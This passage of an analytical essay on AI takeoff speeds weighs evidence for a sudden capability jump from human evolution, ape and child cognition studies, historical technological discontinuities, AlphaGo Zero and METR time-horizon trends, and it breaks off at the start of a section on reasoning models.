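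A jump could happen even with 23 separate requirements, because the number of requirements matters less than how many of them current systems still fail. If a system had 22 skills at 0.95 and one at 0.1, and needed all of them, it would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. Raising the last skill to 0.95 would increase that to 31 per cent. If two skills were at 0.1, raising one of them to 0.95 would increase success only from 0.3 per cent to 3 per cent, and most people would hardly notice.

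## Evidence from human evolution and the brain

General intelligence has appeared at least once already, in humans, and people who expect a jump in AI often appeal to the way it happened. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago.
2. The two species still have similar genomes and similar brains.
3. Only humans build science and industry, and human brains evolved before either existed.
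4. So a small change in design must have made a brain far more general.
5. Therefore a small change in design could do the same for AI.

In his 2021 comments, Yudkowsky estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of human "brain tech" but less than 10 per cent of human impact on the world. He asked where to find a primate that learns to drive with only ten times the human accident rate, or chimpanzees whose spaceships get a tenth of the way to the Moon.

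Step 4 of the argument can be wrong, because humans may owe their success to something other than a better individual brain. Step 5 also may not follow, if evolution worked too differently from the way engineers do.

### How small was the change?

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, date the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees to about 6 million years ago, or about 240,000 generations at 25 years each. The line leading to apes and humans split from the Old World monkeys earlier, between 24 and 29 million years ago.

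The genome limits how much design evolution can build into the brain. A human genome has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, or about 775 megabytes. An adult brain has around 100 trillion connections between neurons. Specifying which of the brain's 86 billion neurons each connection leads to would take about 36 bits per connection, or 450 terabytes in total, more than half a million times what the genome can hold. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain that learns, and Byrnes relies on this when he argues that the algorithm behind human intelligence has to be fairly simple.

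But 775 megabytes is a loose limit, since it could hold a very large computer program with room for thousands of separate ideas. The genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees is not obviously tiny either. In 2005 the Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium reported about 35 million single-letter differences, a little over 1 per cent of the letters it could line up. If half of them arose in the human lineage, an efficient list of those changes would fill more than 20 megabytes. Most of these changes probably don't affect the brain, but nobody knows how many do.

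Human brains are also about three times the size of great apes' brains. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argued in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) that a human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. It has about 86 billion neurons, roughly as many as expected for a primate brain of that size, while a chimpanzee's has about 28 billion. An African elephant's brain has about 257 billion, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles most perception and planning, has under 6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in the human cortex.

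If Herculano-Houzel is right, much of the difference between people and chimpanzees comes from the number of neurons, which counts against a missing ingredient. Progress in AI could still be fast. A model three times as large, trained on three times as much data, needs about nine times the computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, AI could make an equivalent advance in roughly a year without departing from its current trend. This comparison assumes that increasing size helps AI as much as it helped primates, and neuron counts don't show whether the brain's wiring changed too.

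Comparing humans with chimpanzees also leaves out the species in between, because they are extinct. Fossil skulls show brain volume rising from around 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus*, about three million years ago, to around 900 in *Homo erectus* and 1,350 today, so evolution did produce weaker versions of the human brain first. Yudkowsky can fairly answer that these earlier species made little difference to the world. *Homo erectus*, which he calls a slightly worse human, lasted well over a million years without producing anything like a city.

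*Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and farming only about 12,000, so people lived by hunting and gathering for some 96 per cent of our history. Their brains were not very different from ours. Most of the impact that Yudkowsky points to came long after whatever changes evolution made to the brain, when people had accumulated a great deal of knowledge.

### Children and apes

One way to find out what changed is to give the same tests to apes and to children too young for school. Herrmann and colleagues did this with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia, in close contact with humans. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Physical tasks included following a hidden reward as the experimenter moved it, comparing quantities, and using a stick to reach food. Social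 tasks included copying a demonstrated solution, understanding a pointing gesture, and working out what someone was trying to do.

The researchers wanted to distinguish between two explanations of human intelligence. If evolution gave humans a general upgrade, such as better memory or faster learning, children should do better than apes on both social and physical tasks. If it mainly gave them skills for learning from other people, young children should do better than apes on social tasks and about as well on physical ones.

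| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick as a tool | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a reward by its noise | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' goals and gaze | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The scores fit the cultural explanation. A child who learns unusually well from others can pick up counting, maps, tools and eventually physics, all of which took earlier people a very long time to work out. The adult's wide abilities began as a fairly narrow one. This still leaves room for a secret sauce, since one modest change had very broad consequences, but that ingredient would need a large stock of other people's knowledge.

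The social average depends heavily on one short test, learning from a demonstration, which took three trials and counts for a third of the total. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to about 20. The children were also not level with the chimpanzees on every physical task. They did better on all three causality tasks that required a judgement before touching anything, such as finding a reward by its noise. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human skill might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case. That skill would be much closer to the single general ingredient that the "secret sauce" argument proposes.

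De Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, objected that the method put apes at a disadvantage on the tasks where they did badly. A human ran every test, so only the children were dealing with their own species. The children also sat with a parent and heard spoken instructions, while the apes were alone behind a barrier.

Herrmann's team replied that the parents and instructions would have affected physical tasks too, so they could not explain a gap that appeared only on social tasks. The children had also been shyer with the experimenters than the apes were, and the only study the team knew of that directly compared human and ape demonstrators had found no difference. On social learning, the team conceded that apes learn from others quite well but often prefer to solve a problem their own way, whereas children copy the exact method. The largest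 gap in the table may therefore partly measure a preference.

Age is a further complication, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber et al., 2014) compared 48 children with 49 chimpanzees and bonobos of about the same ages, from two to four. The two groups did equally well on physical tasks at age two, but by four the children had improved and the apes had not. The children did better on social tasks from the start, and the gap widened with age. The study also followed 44 young apes for three years, and their development showed a similar pattern.

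We would expect this if early social skills help children learn everything else, but also if a general upgrade to learning takes a few years to show. The experiment can't easily separate these explanations, because no one can ethically raise a child without other people to learn from.

The most damaging result for the test battery came from monkeys. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 13 macaques and 5 baboons scored much like apes on the same tasks. Chimpanzees had a clear lead on causality only because no monkey used the stick, and the macaques beat both ape species on following gaze and reading goals. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Either apes are no cleverer than monkeys or ravens, or the tests miss much of what makes animals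 differ. If the tests do miss much of it, a tie between toddlers and chimpanzees on physical tasks is weak evidence that evolution gave humans no general upgrade.

### How culture accumulates

Even if the cultural explanation is broadly right, it could still involve a threshold. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo draws on simulations by Lewis and Laland in which culture becomes much more valuable as copying becomes more accurate. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill passes along a chain of about 1/(1 − *p*) people before someone gets it wrong. That is 10 people when *p* is 0.9, 20 when it is 0.95 and 100 when it is 0.99. Slightly more accurate copying therefore preserves skills for much longer, which gives people more time to improve them.

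A skill such as making fishing nets spreads if each person who has it teaches more than one other on average, and eventually dies out if each teaches fewer than one. The same arithmetic applies to the nuclear pile. A small genetic improvement in teaching or imitation could therefore carry a population past the threshold at which a skill sustains itself.

One reader of Ngo's post objected that some skills are easier to copy than others. A group might pass on fishing long before it can pass on house-building, so each skill would have its own threshold and the number of skills it keeps could grow gradually. Ngo accepted the point but thought accurate copying matters more when skills depend on one another, as metal tools depend on knowing how to control fire.

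Culture may not make individuals cleverer at all. *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?* (2017) notes the paradox that an animal able to copy a solution has less need to find one. Culture might increase what a population can do while reducing the pressure on each member to think.

The most important difference for AI is that the culture already exists. The first humans who could learn well from others had little to learn. Developers train a language model on a large share of everything people have written, and reward it from the start for using that knowledge. If humans pulled away from chimpanzees mainly by gaining access to accumulated knowledge, AI has already had much of that one-time gain. AI systems might still gain the other half of culture, the ability to add to that knowledge and learn from one another's additions.

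### Does the whole cortex use one algorithm?

There is a separate biological argument for the premise that general intelligence rests on few ideas. In the 1970s the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle noticed that the parts of the cortex that handle sight, hearing, touch and movement look much alike under a microscope. He proposed that they all perform the same basic operation and differ mainly in what they are connected to. If he is right, a single learning method could underlie seeing, speaking and planning. Byrnes accepts a version of this. He describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts in a random state, and calls it "basically the secret sauce of human intelligence".

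The best-known experiments in favour of the one-algorithm view used ferrets. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay defending that view, recounts how Sharma and colleagues (2000) redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of young ferrets so that visual signals reached the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex then developed cells that respond to edges at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex normally do. In a companion study, von Melchner and colleagues rewired one side of the brain and taught the animals to go to one spout when they saw a light and to another when they heard a sound. When a light reached only the rewired side, the ferrets went to the spout for light, so they apparently saw it with cortex that normally processes sound.

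People's brains adapt in similar ways. The essay describes blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Brain scans show that these people process the echoes largely in cortex that sighted people use for vision.

However, the rewired ferrets saw less well than normal ones. The essay suggests that crude surgery could be the reason. Or it could be that auditory cortex differs slightly from visual cortex to begin with. The experiment is consistent with either explanation.

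Anatomy gives some support to that second explanation. The part of the cortex that controls movement has no clear fourth layer, but the part that first receives signals from the eyes has a thick, elaborate one. *The Basic Nonuniformity of the Cerebral Cortex* (Herculano-Houzel et al., 2008) found that the number of neurons beneath a square millimetre of cortical surface varies about threefold across primate species, so Mountcastle's repeating units are not identical in all primates.

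Some abilities also seem tied to particular tissue. Farah and colleagues (2000) studied a boy known as Adam, who suffered brain damage when he was one day old. At 16 he still had great difficulty recognising faces, more than he had with other objects. If any piece of cortex could learn any task, another part should have taken over face recognition by then. But Adam is only one patient, and damage on both sides of his brain may have left no region with the right connections.

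The cortex probably has one general way of learning, with settings that vary from region to region. That would still support the view that intelligence is simple. It would lend much less support to the argument from chimpanzees, because chimpanzees have this kind of cortex too, as do ferrets and mice. Mammals learned this way for well over a hundred million years before any of them did science, so the right learning algorithm was not enough by itself to make an animal generally intelligent in the sense that matters here.

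Byrnes answers that a mouse has the algorithm but very little hardware to run it on, and that evolution enlarges brains slowly because they need a lot of energy. Engineers who discovered the algorithm could run it at human scale immediately. This turns his case into an overhang argument, which no longer depends on the change between apes and people being small.

### Did language come from a single mutation?

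Perhaps the most literal secret sauce proposed in biology is an operation called Merge. In *Why Only Us* (2016), the linguists Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky argue that it is the core of human language. Merge combines two items into a new unit, which it can then combine with something else. It joins "the" and "dog" to make "the dog", joins that to "chased", and can go on without limit. Berwick and Chomsky think Merge arose from a minor genetic change in one individual, sometime between about 200,000 and 60,000 years ago.

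They think Merge had to appear all at once because a mind either can combine its own combinations or cannot. This resembles the premise that a nearly complete system gets little benefit. But an operation that is indivisible in theory may still depend on brain machinery that evolved in stages, with some parts first doing other jobs, such as planning a sequence of movements.

In *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* (2020), De Boer and colleagues tested whether evolutionary theory favours a single-mutation explanation of human language. A useful mutation must first arise, then spread through the population instead of disappearing by bad luck while only a few individuals carry it. By a standard approximation, a mutation that gives its carriers 1 per cent more offspring has about a 2 per cent chance of taking over, while one that doubles their offspring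 has about an 86 per cent chance.

So a mutation with a huge benefit is about 44 times as likely to spread through the whole population once it exists. But such mutations are extremely rare, because a random change to a working organism seldom does so much good. When de Boer and colleagues combined the two probabilities, they found that the rarity outweighed the advantage. The most likely route to language was a moderate number of mutations, each with a moderate effect.

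Their result describes what to expect before looking at language itself, so direct genetic evidence for one decisive mutation could overturn it. Without such evidence, evolutionary theory gives no special reason to believe there was one. Even if language took many mutations, they could have assembled a single mechanism, just as a programmer can take twenty edits to write one clever function.

Language models learned from examples to produce very complex grammatical sentences, although no one built Merge into them. If fluent language were the last ingredient of general intelligence, AI would have been general for several years.

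### Would engineers miss what evolution missed?

Even if a small change to an ape brain made it much more general, that may be weak evidence about AI. Christiano argued in 2018 that chimpanzees are nearly useless, by human standards, because nothing selected them to be useful. Evolution selects for leaving descendants, and it can improve that smoothly while other traits, including the ability to do science, stay the same for a long time and then change quickly. Engineers select for usefulness directly, so he expects AI's usefulness to rise more steadily.

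He added that evolution can't select skills for their benefit to distant descendants. Intelligence also benefits whole groups, while selection acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from teaching what they know. A modest improvement in culture might therefore have been available for millions of years without natural selection favouring it.

One defender of this view compares evolution to a student who studies physics for years and then needs some abstract algebra. The student learns it quickly after so much practice with related mathematics. A graph of the student's skill at algebra would show a sudden jump, but only because the student had been trying to learn something else.

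Yudkowsky replied that Christiano was arguing from ignorance. Evolution worked differently from AI development, so AI may progress differently, but that doesn't support the particular smooth curve Christiano expects. Yudkowsky argued that the human case still shows what designs are possible. In his words, "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side". He reasoned that natural selection can add only a limited number of genes in a few million years, yet humans gained many abilities together, so there must be some compact way to add them all.

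He also suggested what the addition might have been. In his rough sketch, chimpanzees already have perception, some imagination, a library of concepts, memory for events and practical skills, and adding some reflection would produce a human. The sketch is specific enough to dispute. On the cultural explanation, the addition would be something more like close imitation.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* supports Yudkowsky's view by treating evolution as a search through a landscape of possible designs, where height represents intelligence. Evolution moves in small steps, so if it suddenly gained a lot of height, the landscape must have a cliff there, and engineers might reach the same cliff. The essay calls this weak evidence for a jump, which seems about right. A defender of Christiano can reply that evolution didn't favour intelligence for most of its history, and that once it did, it climbed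 a, steep slope with no cliff.

Ngo tried to make the dispute more precise by asking whether simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and whether engineers will keep pursuing every simple change that would make AI much more powerful. Christiano's argument depends on the answer to both being yes. If simple changes were available, evolution did not produce them, and someone who wanted culture could have found them earlier, so ability would have risen more smoothly. Engineers will lose that advantage if they overlook the equivalent changes in AI.

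Ngo put the chance of a yes for chimpanzees at about 50 per cent. He considered three explanations of why they have so little culture, and estimated how likely each was to be the main reason. Culture may not be much use until an animal's other skills are good enough (40 per cent). Evolution may have missed it, because a talented speaker gains nothing without a listener and listeners have to worry about lies (45 per cent). Or the necessary skills may be complicated (15 per cent). He had doubts about the second explanation, though he rated it highest, because many animals help their relatives despite similar obstacles, and culture could have begun within families.

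He put the probability of a yes on engineers at only about 30 per cent. Researchers largely abandoned neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969, so a whole field can dismiss a good idea. Modern developers rely on automatic training and do not understand in detail what it produces, which makes a missing feature harder to notice. They may not be able to specify what they want and end up training on whatever looks difficult and is easy to score. That would make them more like evolution than Christiano supposes.

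If the two answers are independent, Ngo's numbers imply a 15 per cent chance that Christiano's whole argument holds. Yet Ngo said he had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because the questions are vague and cover a small part of the subject. His second question may also set too strict a standard. Progress can stay fairly smooth if engineers find enough of the simple improvements that no single one they miss is worth as much as the rest put together.

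*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* gives a different reason to doubt the comparison, arguing that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. An animal can learn far faster during its lifetime than its species evolves, but almost all of that knowledge dies with it. Culture let humans pass on much more of what they learned. AI developers have never had quite the same problem, since they can carry data, code and trained networks over from one system to the next. But much of what a model works out during a task can still be lost when the task ends, so AI may have a smaller version of the problem.

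Events since 2021 favour Christiano on one point. Yudkowsky described the AI of that time as broad but shallow, able to cover many subjects by absorbing patterns but lacking some of a chimpanzee's deeper machinery. He allowed that training on huge amounts of data might produce some abilities in another way. Such training has since brought AI to research mathematics without a chimpanzee-like stage, and AI was useful for many other things before it got there.

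### How far one case can move the odds

Christiano wrote that the prior probability of his story limits how much anyone should learn from the human case. If a secret sauce would have made the human leap certain, and the leap still had a probability *q* of happening for his reasons without one, then observing the leap multiplies the odds in favour of a secret sauce by 1/*q*.

Someone who starts out thinking there is a one in three chance of a secret sauce has odds of 1 to 2. If *q* is 0.5, the odds double to 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. If *q* is 0.1, the odds become 5 to 1, or 83 per cent. Yudkowsky's answer amounts to saying that *q* is low, because people who invent a theory to explain away an awkward fact usually think it more plausible than it is.

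The tests on children and apes are useful here because psychologists ran them for reasons unrelated to AI. They make it more believable that humans pulled ahead through culture, which raises *q* and weakens the case for a secret sauce. They would raise *q* further if chimpanzees and macaques scored differently on them.

We can infer little about how often evolution makes this leap from one success on Earth, because only a species that has made the leap can ask how it happened. This matters less for judging the size of the change, since people can compare themselves with chimpanzees and try to work out what differs, however rare the leap is.

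A second case would help more than further argument about human evolution. Ngo imagined breeding monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that had made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. If they advanced steadily, Christiano would be right that human progress was abrupt because evolution had been selecting for something else. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting the monkeys' progress to be about as abrupt as ours.

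## Evidence from past progress in technology and AI

As far as anyone knows, evolution has only once produced a species that does science. But people have made thousands of inventions, so we can check how often technology jumps ahead of its trend. Much of Christiano's case against a secret sauce depended on his impression of that record.

### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts checked the historical record more systematically in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it completed in April 2020. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump and collected historical figures on a relevant measure for each, such as how much cotton a person could clean in a day. They extended the earlier trend, usually as a straight line or as steady percentage growth, and compared it with what happened. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. If it reaches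 800 five years later, it has made 100 years' progress in 5, so the jump counts as 95 years.

The researchers counted jumps of more than 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if, in their judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough for the new figure to stand out. In 38 trends from about 21 areas of technology, they found 88 jumps, of which 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused those 14, because some affected more than one trend.

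| Event | What jumped | Years of past progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of an artificial object | 227 |
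| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of mass | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

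AI Impacts (2019) found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of 38 trends, or 32 per cent. That probably overstates how often technology jumps, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends with jumps and had no formal procedure for choosing them. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found a "big" jump in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, the share falls to 8 per cent.

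About 14 per cent of the progress in an average trend took place during large, robust jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) uses this figure as the chance that a given level of progress arrives in a jump. An average trend had such a jump about once in a thousand years, so one might put the chance of a jump in AI over the next decade at 1 per cent. The 14 per cent figure is more useful here because the question is how AI will pass the level of human generality, whenever that happens.

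### Designs that fail without their last part

The secret sauce argument is about designs that achieve little until the last part is in place. About half of the ten events fit that description. For example, a telegraph cable that stops a mile short of Ireland carries no messages, and an aeroplane with a range of 1,500 miles can't cross 1,600 miles of ocean. Most of the others happened because someone decided to build something enormous. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that size was worth building, and it ran at a loss for years.

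This gives the "secret sauce" argument some support, since jumps may be more common among all-or-nothing designs than among inventions in general. We can't turn it into a probability without knowing how many all-or-nothing designs caused no jump, which AI Impacts did not count.

The first telegraph cable fits poorly with Christiano's expectation that a clumsy early version will make the arrival of a new technology less abrupt. The cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, was slower than a ship for messages longer than about 1,400 words, and failed after about a month. Even so, its speed for short messages was two thousand years ahead of the trend.

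The transatlantic flight fits his view better. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for 16 years before John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed the ocean at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Anyone plotting the range of aeroplanes could have seen this jump in crossing speed coming. Grace makes a similar point about the intercontinental missile, which had to travel extremely fast to go that far. Steady progress on a component can therefore cause a jump in the result that people could predict by tracking the component, but a missing idea has no such component to track.

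Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Progress sped up or slowed down sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 superconductor and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards.

### Nuclear weapons and the choice of measure

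The atomic bomb is the favourite example of people who expect a jump. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of each. Over about a thousand years, the best figure had risen from 0.5 to 2, doubling about every 500 years. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 reached about 4,500. That is about 11 more doublings, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts fitted the data more carefully and got about 7,000 years.

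The jump disappears if we measure cost instead (all figures are in 2014 dollars):

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, including development | $111,000 |

These rough estimates favour conventional explosives because they leave out delivery and the cost of the rest of the bomb. Dropping 20,000 tons of TNT would have taken about two thousand fully loaded flights by the largest American bomber of the war, whereas an atomic bomb needed one. A general staff that looked only at the price of explosives would have badly misjudged the change.

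AI Impacts attributes the size of the jump in explosive power from conventional to nuclear bombs to the enormous gap between the energy of chemical reactions and that of nuclear ones. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass, which is why a half-finished bomb is useless, but this threshold explains less of the jump than people often assume. Similarly, someone who believes in a secret sauce needs to show both that a nearly complete mind achieves little and that a complete one would be far more capable than existing AI.

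Unlike a longer-range aeroplane, the nuclear bomb came from a possibility that most physicists had not taken seriously a few years earlier. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* points out that nobody had considered investing in a nuclear bomb and then rejected the idea. Governments could hardly have made its arrival more gradual by paying for a worse version sooner.

Yudkowsky's other examples of sudden progress include the Wright Flyer, AlphaFold 2 and Bitcoin. Whether they look sudden also depends on what we plot. The Wright Flyer came close to being an invention that needed only one last part, because gliders and light engines already existed and the Wright brothers mainly added a way to control an aircraft in flight. But it flew only a few hundred feet, at about 30 miles an hour, a speed an ocean liner could average by 1909. Airspeed records from 1903 to 1976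 contain just one jump of more than ten years' worth of progress, in 1956. Although the invention was sudden, the jump in transatlantic travel came 16 years later.

Whether AlphaFold 2 was a sudden jump depends on how far back we start the trend. In CASP, a contest held every two years to predict protein shapes, the best typical score on the hardest proteins was roughly 40 out of 100 in 2016, just under 60 in 2018, when DeepMind entered its first version, and 87 in 2020 with AlphaFold 2. Scores had risen slowly for a decade before 2016, so AlphaFold 2 was a huge jump compared with the longer trend. At the pace set between 2016 and 2018, though, the same gain would have taken about three years instead of two.

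Bitcoin went from nonexistence to a working currency with no central operator in 2009, but its economic importance took years to develop. In 2010, someone paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas.

AI Impacts found that its 16 measures of a product's features, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for its other 22 measures. Progress may be smoother on whatever people care about most, because they have already looked hard for small improvements. If that holds for AI, the amount of useful work a dollar buys should rise more smoothly than the score on any one test.

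### Hanson's citation test

In a March 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposed a test that did not depend on choosing famous inventions. He argued that one AI team could leap far ahead of the rest only if AI progress were unusually lumpy, meaning that it came in a few large steps instead of many small ones. Large advances generally attract more citations than small ones, so if AI research is unusually lumpy, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of the field's citations.

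A review in *Science* described how citations vary across fields. If you divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, most fields follow nearly the same curve. It is roughly lognormal, meaning the logarithms of the numbers form a bell curve. If the standard deviation of those natural logarithms is 1.1, the top 1 per cent of papers receive about 11 per cent of all citations. In a field where citations were unusually concentrated, with a standard deviation of 2, the top 1 per cent would receive about 37 per cent, a difference that would be easy to notice.

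Robin Hanson expected recent progress in machine learning to resemble progress in other fields. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he illustrated his old point about the value of small insights with locomotives, whose speed and efficiency improved in steps that were mostly small compared with the total gain.

Hanson himself raised the most serious objection, that citations might reflect only a paper's rank within its field. If so, the best paper of the year would collect about the same share of citations whether it was a revolution or merely the best of a dull year. Hanson thought this would be surprising and wanted evidence that fields really do differ in lumpiness. But the sameness of the curve across fields is a reason for suspicion, because it could mean either that progress is equally lumpy in chemistry, history and computer science, or that researchers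 everywhere cite in similar ways.

Readers of Overcoming Bias also objected that companies may keep their most important work secret, in which case citations would miss it. Hanson replied that people who claimed AI was progressing in lumps were pointing to published results, so his test applied to those. That was a good answer in 2018, but it is weaker now that leading companies keep much of their method secret, as OpenAI did when it released its first reasoning model in 2024.

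Another reader returned to the example of the atomic bomb, where each small improvement added nothing to the yield until the whole design came together. The papers behind such a project could be cited about equally often, even though the final result was one enormous jump. Hanson's test can show whether a few ideas get most of the credit, but it could fail to detect a missing gear.

Hanson also suggested looking at the value of patents, which might avoid some of these problems. In 2025, *Nature* ranked the most-cited papers of this century, and a paper on residual networks, a deep-learning design, came first. This is weak evidence for lumpiness because Hanson's method divides by the field's average, and AI is now a huge field with a high average. We also can't infer much about the shape of the whole curve from a single paper at the top.

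### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned Go without studying human games, starting with random moves and improving by playing against itself. DeepMind reported that after three hours it played like a human beginner, and after 36 hours it had passed the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol. After three days it beat that version 100 games to 0.

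Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson, who had expected accumulated knowledge to matter more than a system's design. AlphaGo Zero used none of the knowledge of Go that humans had built up over centuries, yet it was stronger than its predecessor. It was also simpler, with one neural network instead of two, and one laboratory had built it without needing parts from a wide market of suppliers. Yudkowsky acknowledged that it was not a general AI, but argued that its capability had risen rapidly without generality or self-improvement, so neither was necessary for rapid progress.

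AlphaGo Zero looks less dramatic in DeepMind's ratings. A lead of 200 points means the stronger player should win about three games in four.

| Program | Date | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, a leading earlier program | before AlphaGo | about 1,930 |
| AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 |
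| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days' training | October 2017 | 5,185 |

The big jump in strength came with the original AlphaGo, which was about 1,200 points above the best of its predecessors. AlphaGo Zero was only 327 points above Master, the smallest step in the table. AlphaGo Zero's steep rise over three days happened within one training run, so it doesn't show how quickly Go programs improved from one to the next. It is relevant to how quickly an AI could become capable once someone had a finished design, which is what Byrnes worries about.

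Hanson replied that one unusually large advance should hardly change anyone's estimate of how large advances usually are, just as one great earthquake should hardly change our estimate of how often they happen. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. Suppose advances this large arrive at random, once every 20 years on average if AI is ordinarily lumpy and once every 5 years if it is very lumpy. The chance of exactly one in a decade is about 30 per cent in the first case and 27 per cent in the second, so seeing one is almost no evidence either way. The chance of exactly two is about 8 per cent in the first case and still 27 per cent in the second, so a second large advance would favour the very lumpy case by more than 3 to 1.

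A second case may have followed soon after. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on the AI Impacts study, wrote that much the same could be said of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI took a simple, existing design, used far more computing power, and beat many specialised programs without training the model for their particular tasks. This supports Yudkowsky's view that one simple system can replace many complicated ones. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human data, GPT-3 learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it also supports Hanson's view that breadth comes from a vast stock of knowledge.

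Hanson said in 2019 that AlphaGo was a large single advance, but one consistent with 70 years of progress in computing. In the same conversation he said human-level AI was at least a century away, which now looks badly wrong. He could have been right about the size of the advances even if he underestimated how fast they would come.

### Time horizons

Go ratings measure only one game, so many researchers now use a broader measure called the time horizon, which the non-profit evaluator METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model itself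 works, since a model may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 197 days over the whole record (about 3.6-fold growth a year), but every 131 days since 2023 (about 7-fold a year). By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (about 10-fold a year). The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

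With growth this fast, AI Impacts' way of sizing jumps is nearly useless. A ten-year jump, the smallest that AI Impacts counted, would multiply the horizon by about ten billion, from 27 hours to more than a hundred million years of human work. So the absence of such a jump in recent AI is not reassuring. Even a one-year jump would take AI from tasks of three or four working days to tasks of nearly seven weeks, which is the kind of change people fear from a missing ingredient.

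The doubling time is more robust than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons could all be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow.

The uncertainty can be even larger for a single model. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours, which covers more than a year of progress at the current rate. A model could therefore be several months ahead of or behind the trend without anyone being able to tell from its horizon alone.

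### Did reasoning models cause a jump?

The best candidate for a recent break in the trend is the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first well-known one, in September 2024. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching correct answers.

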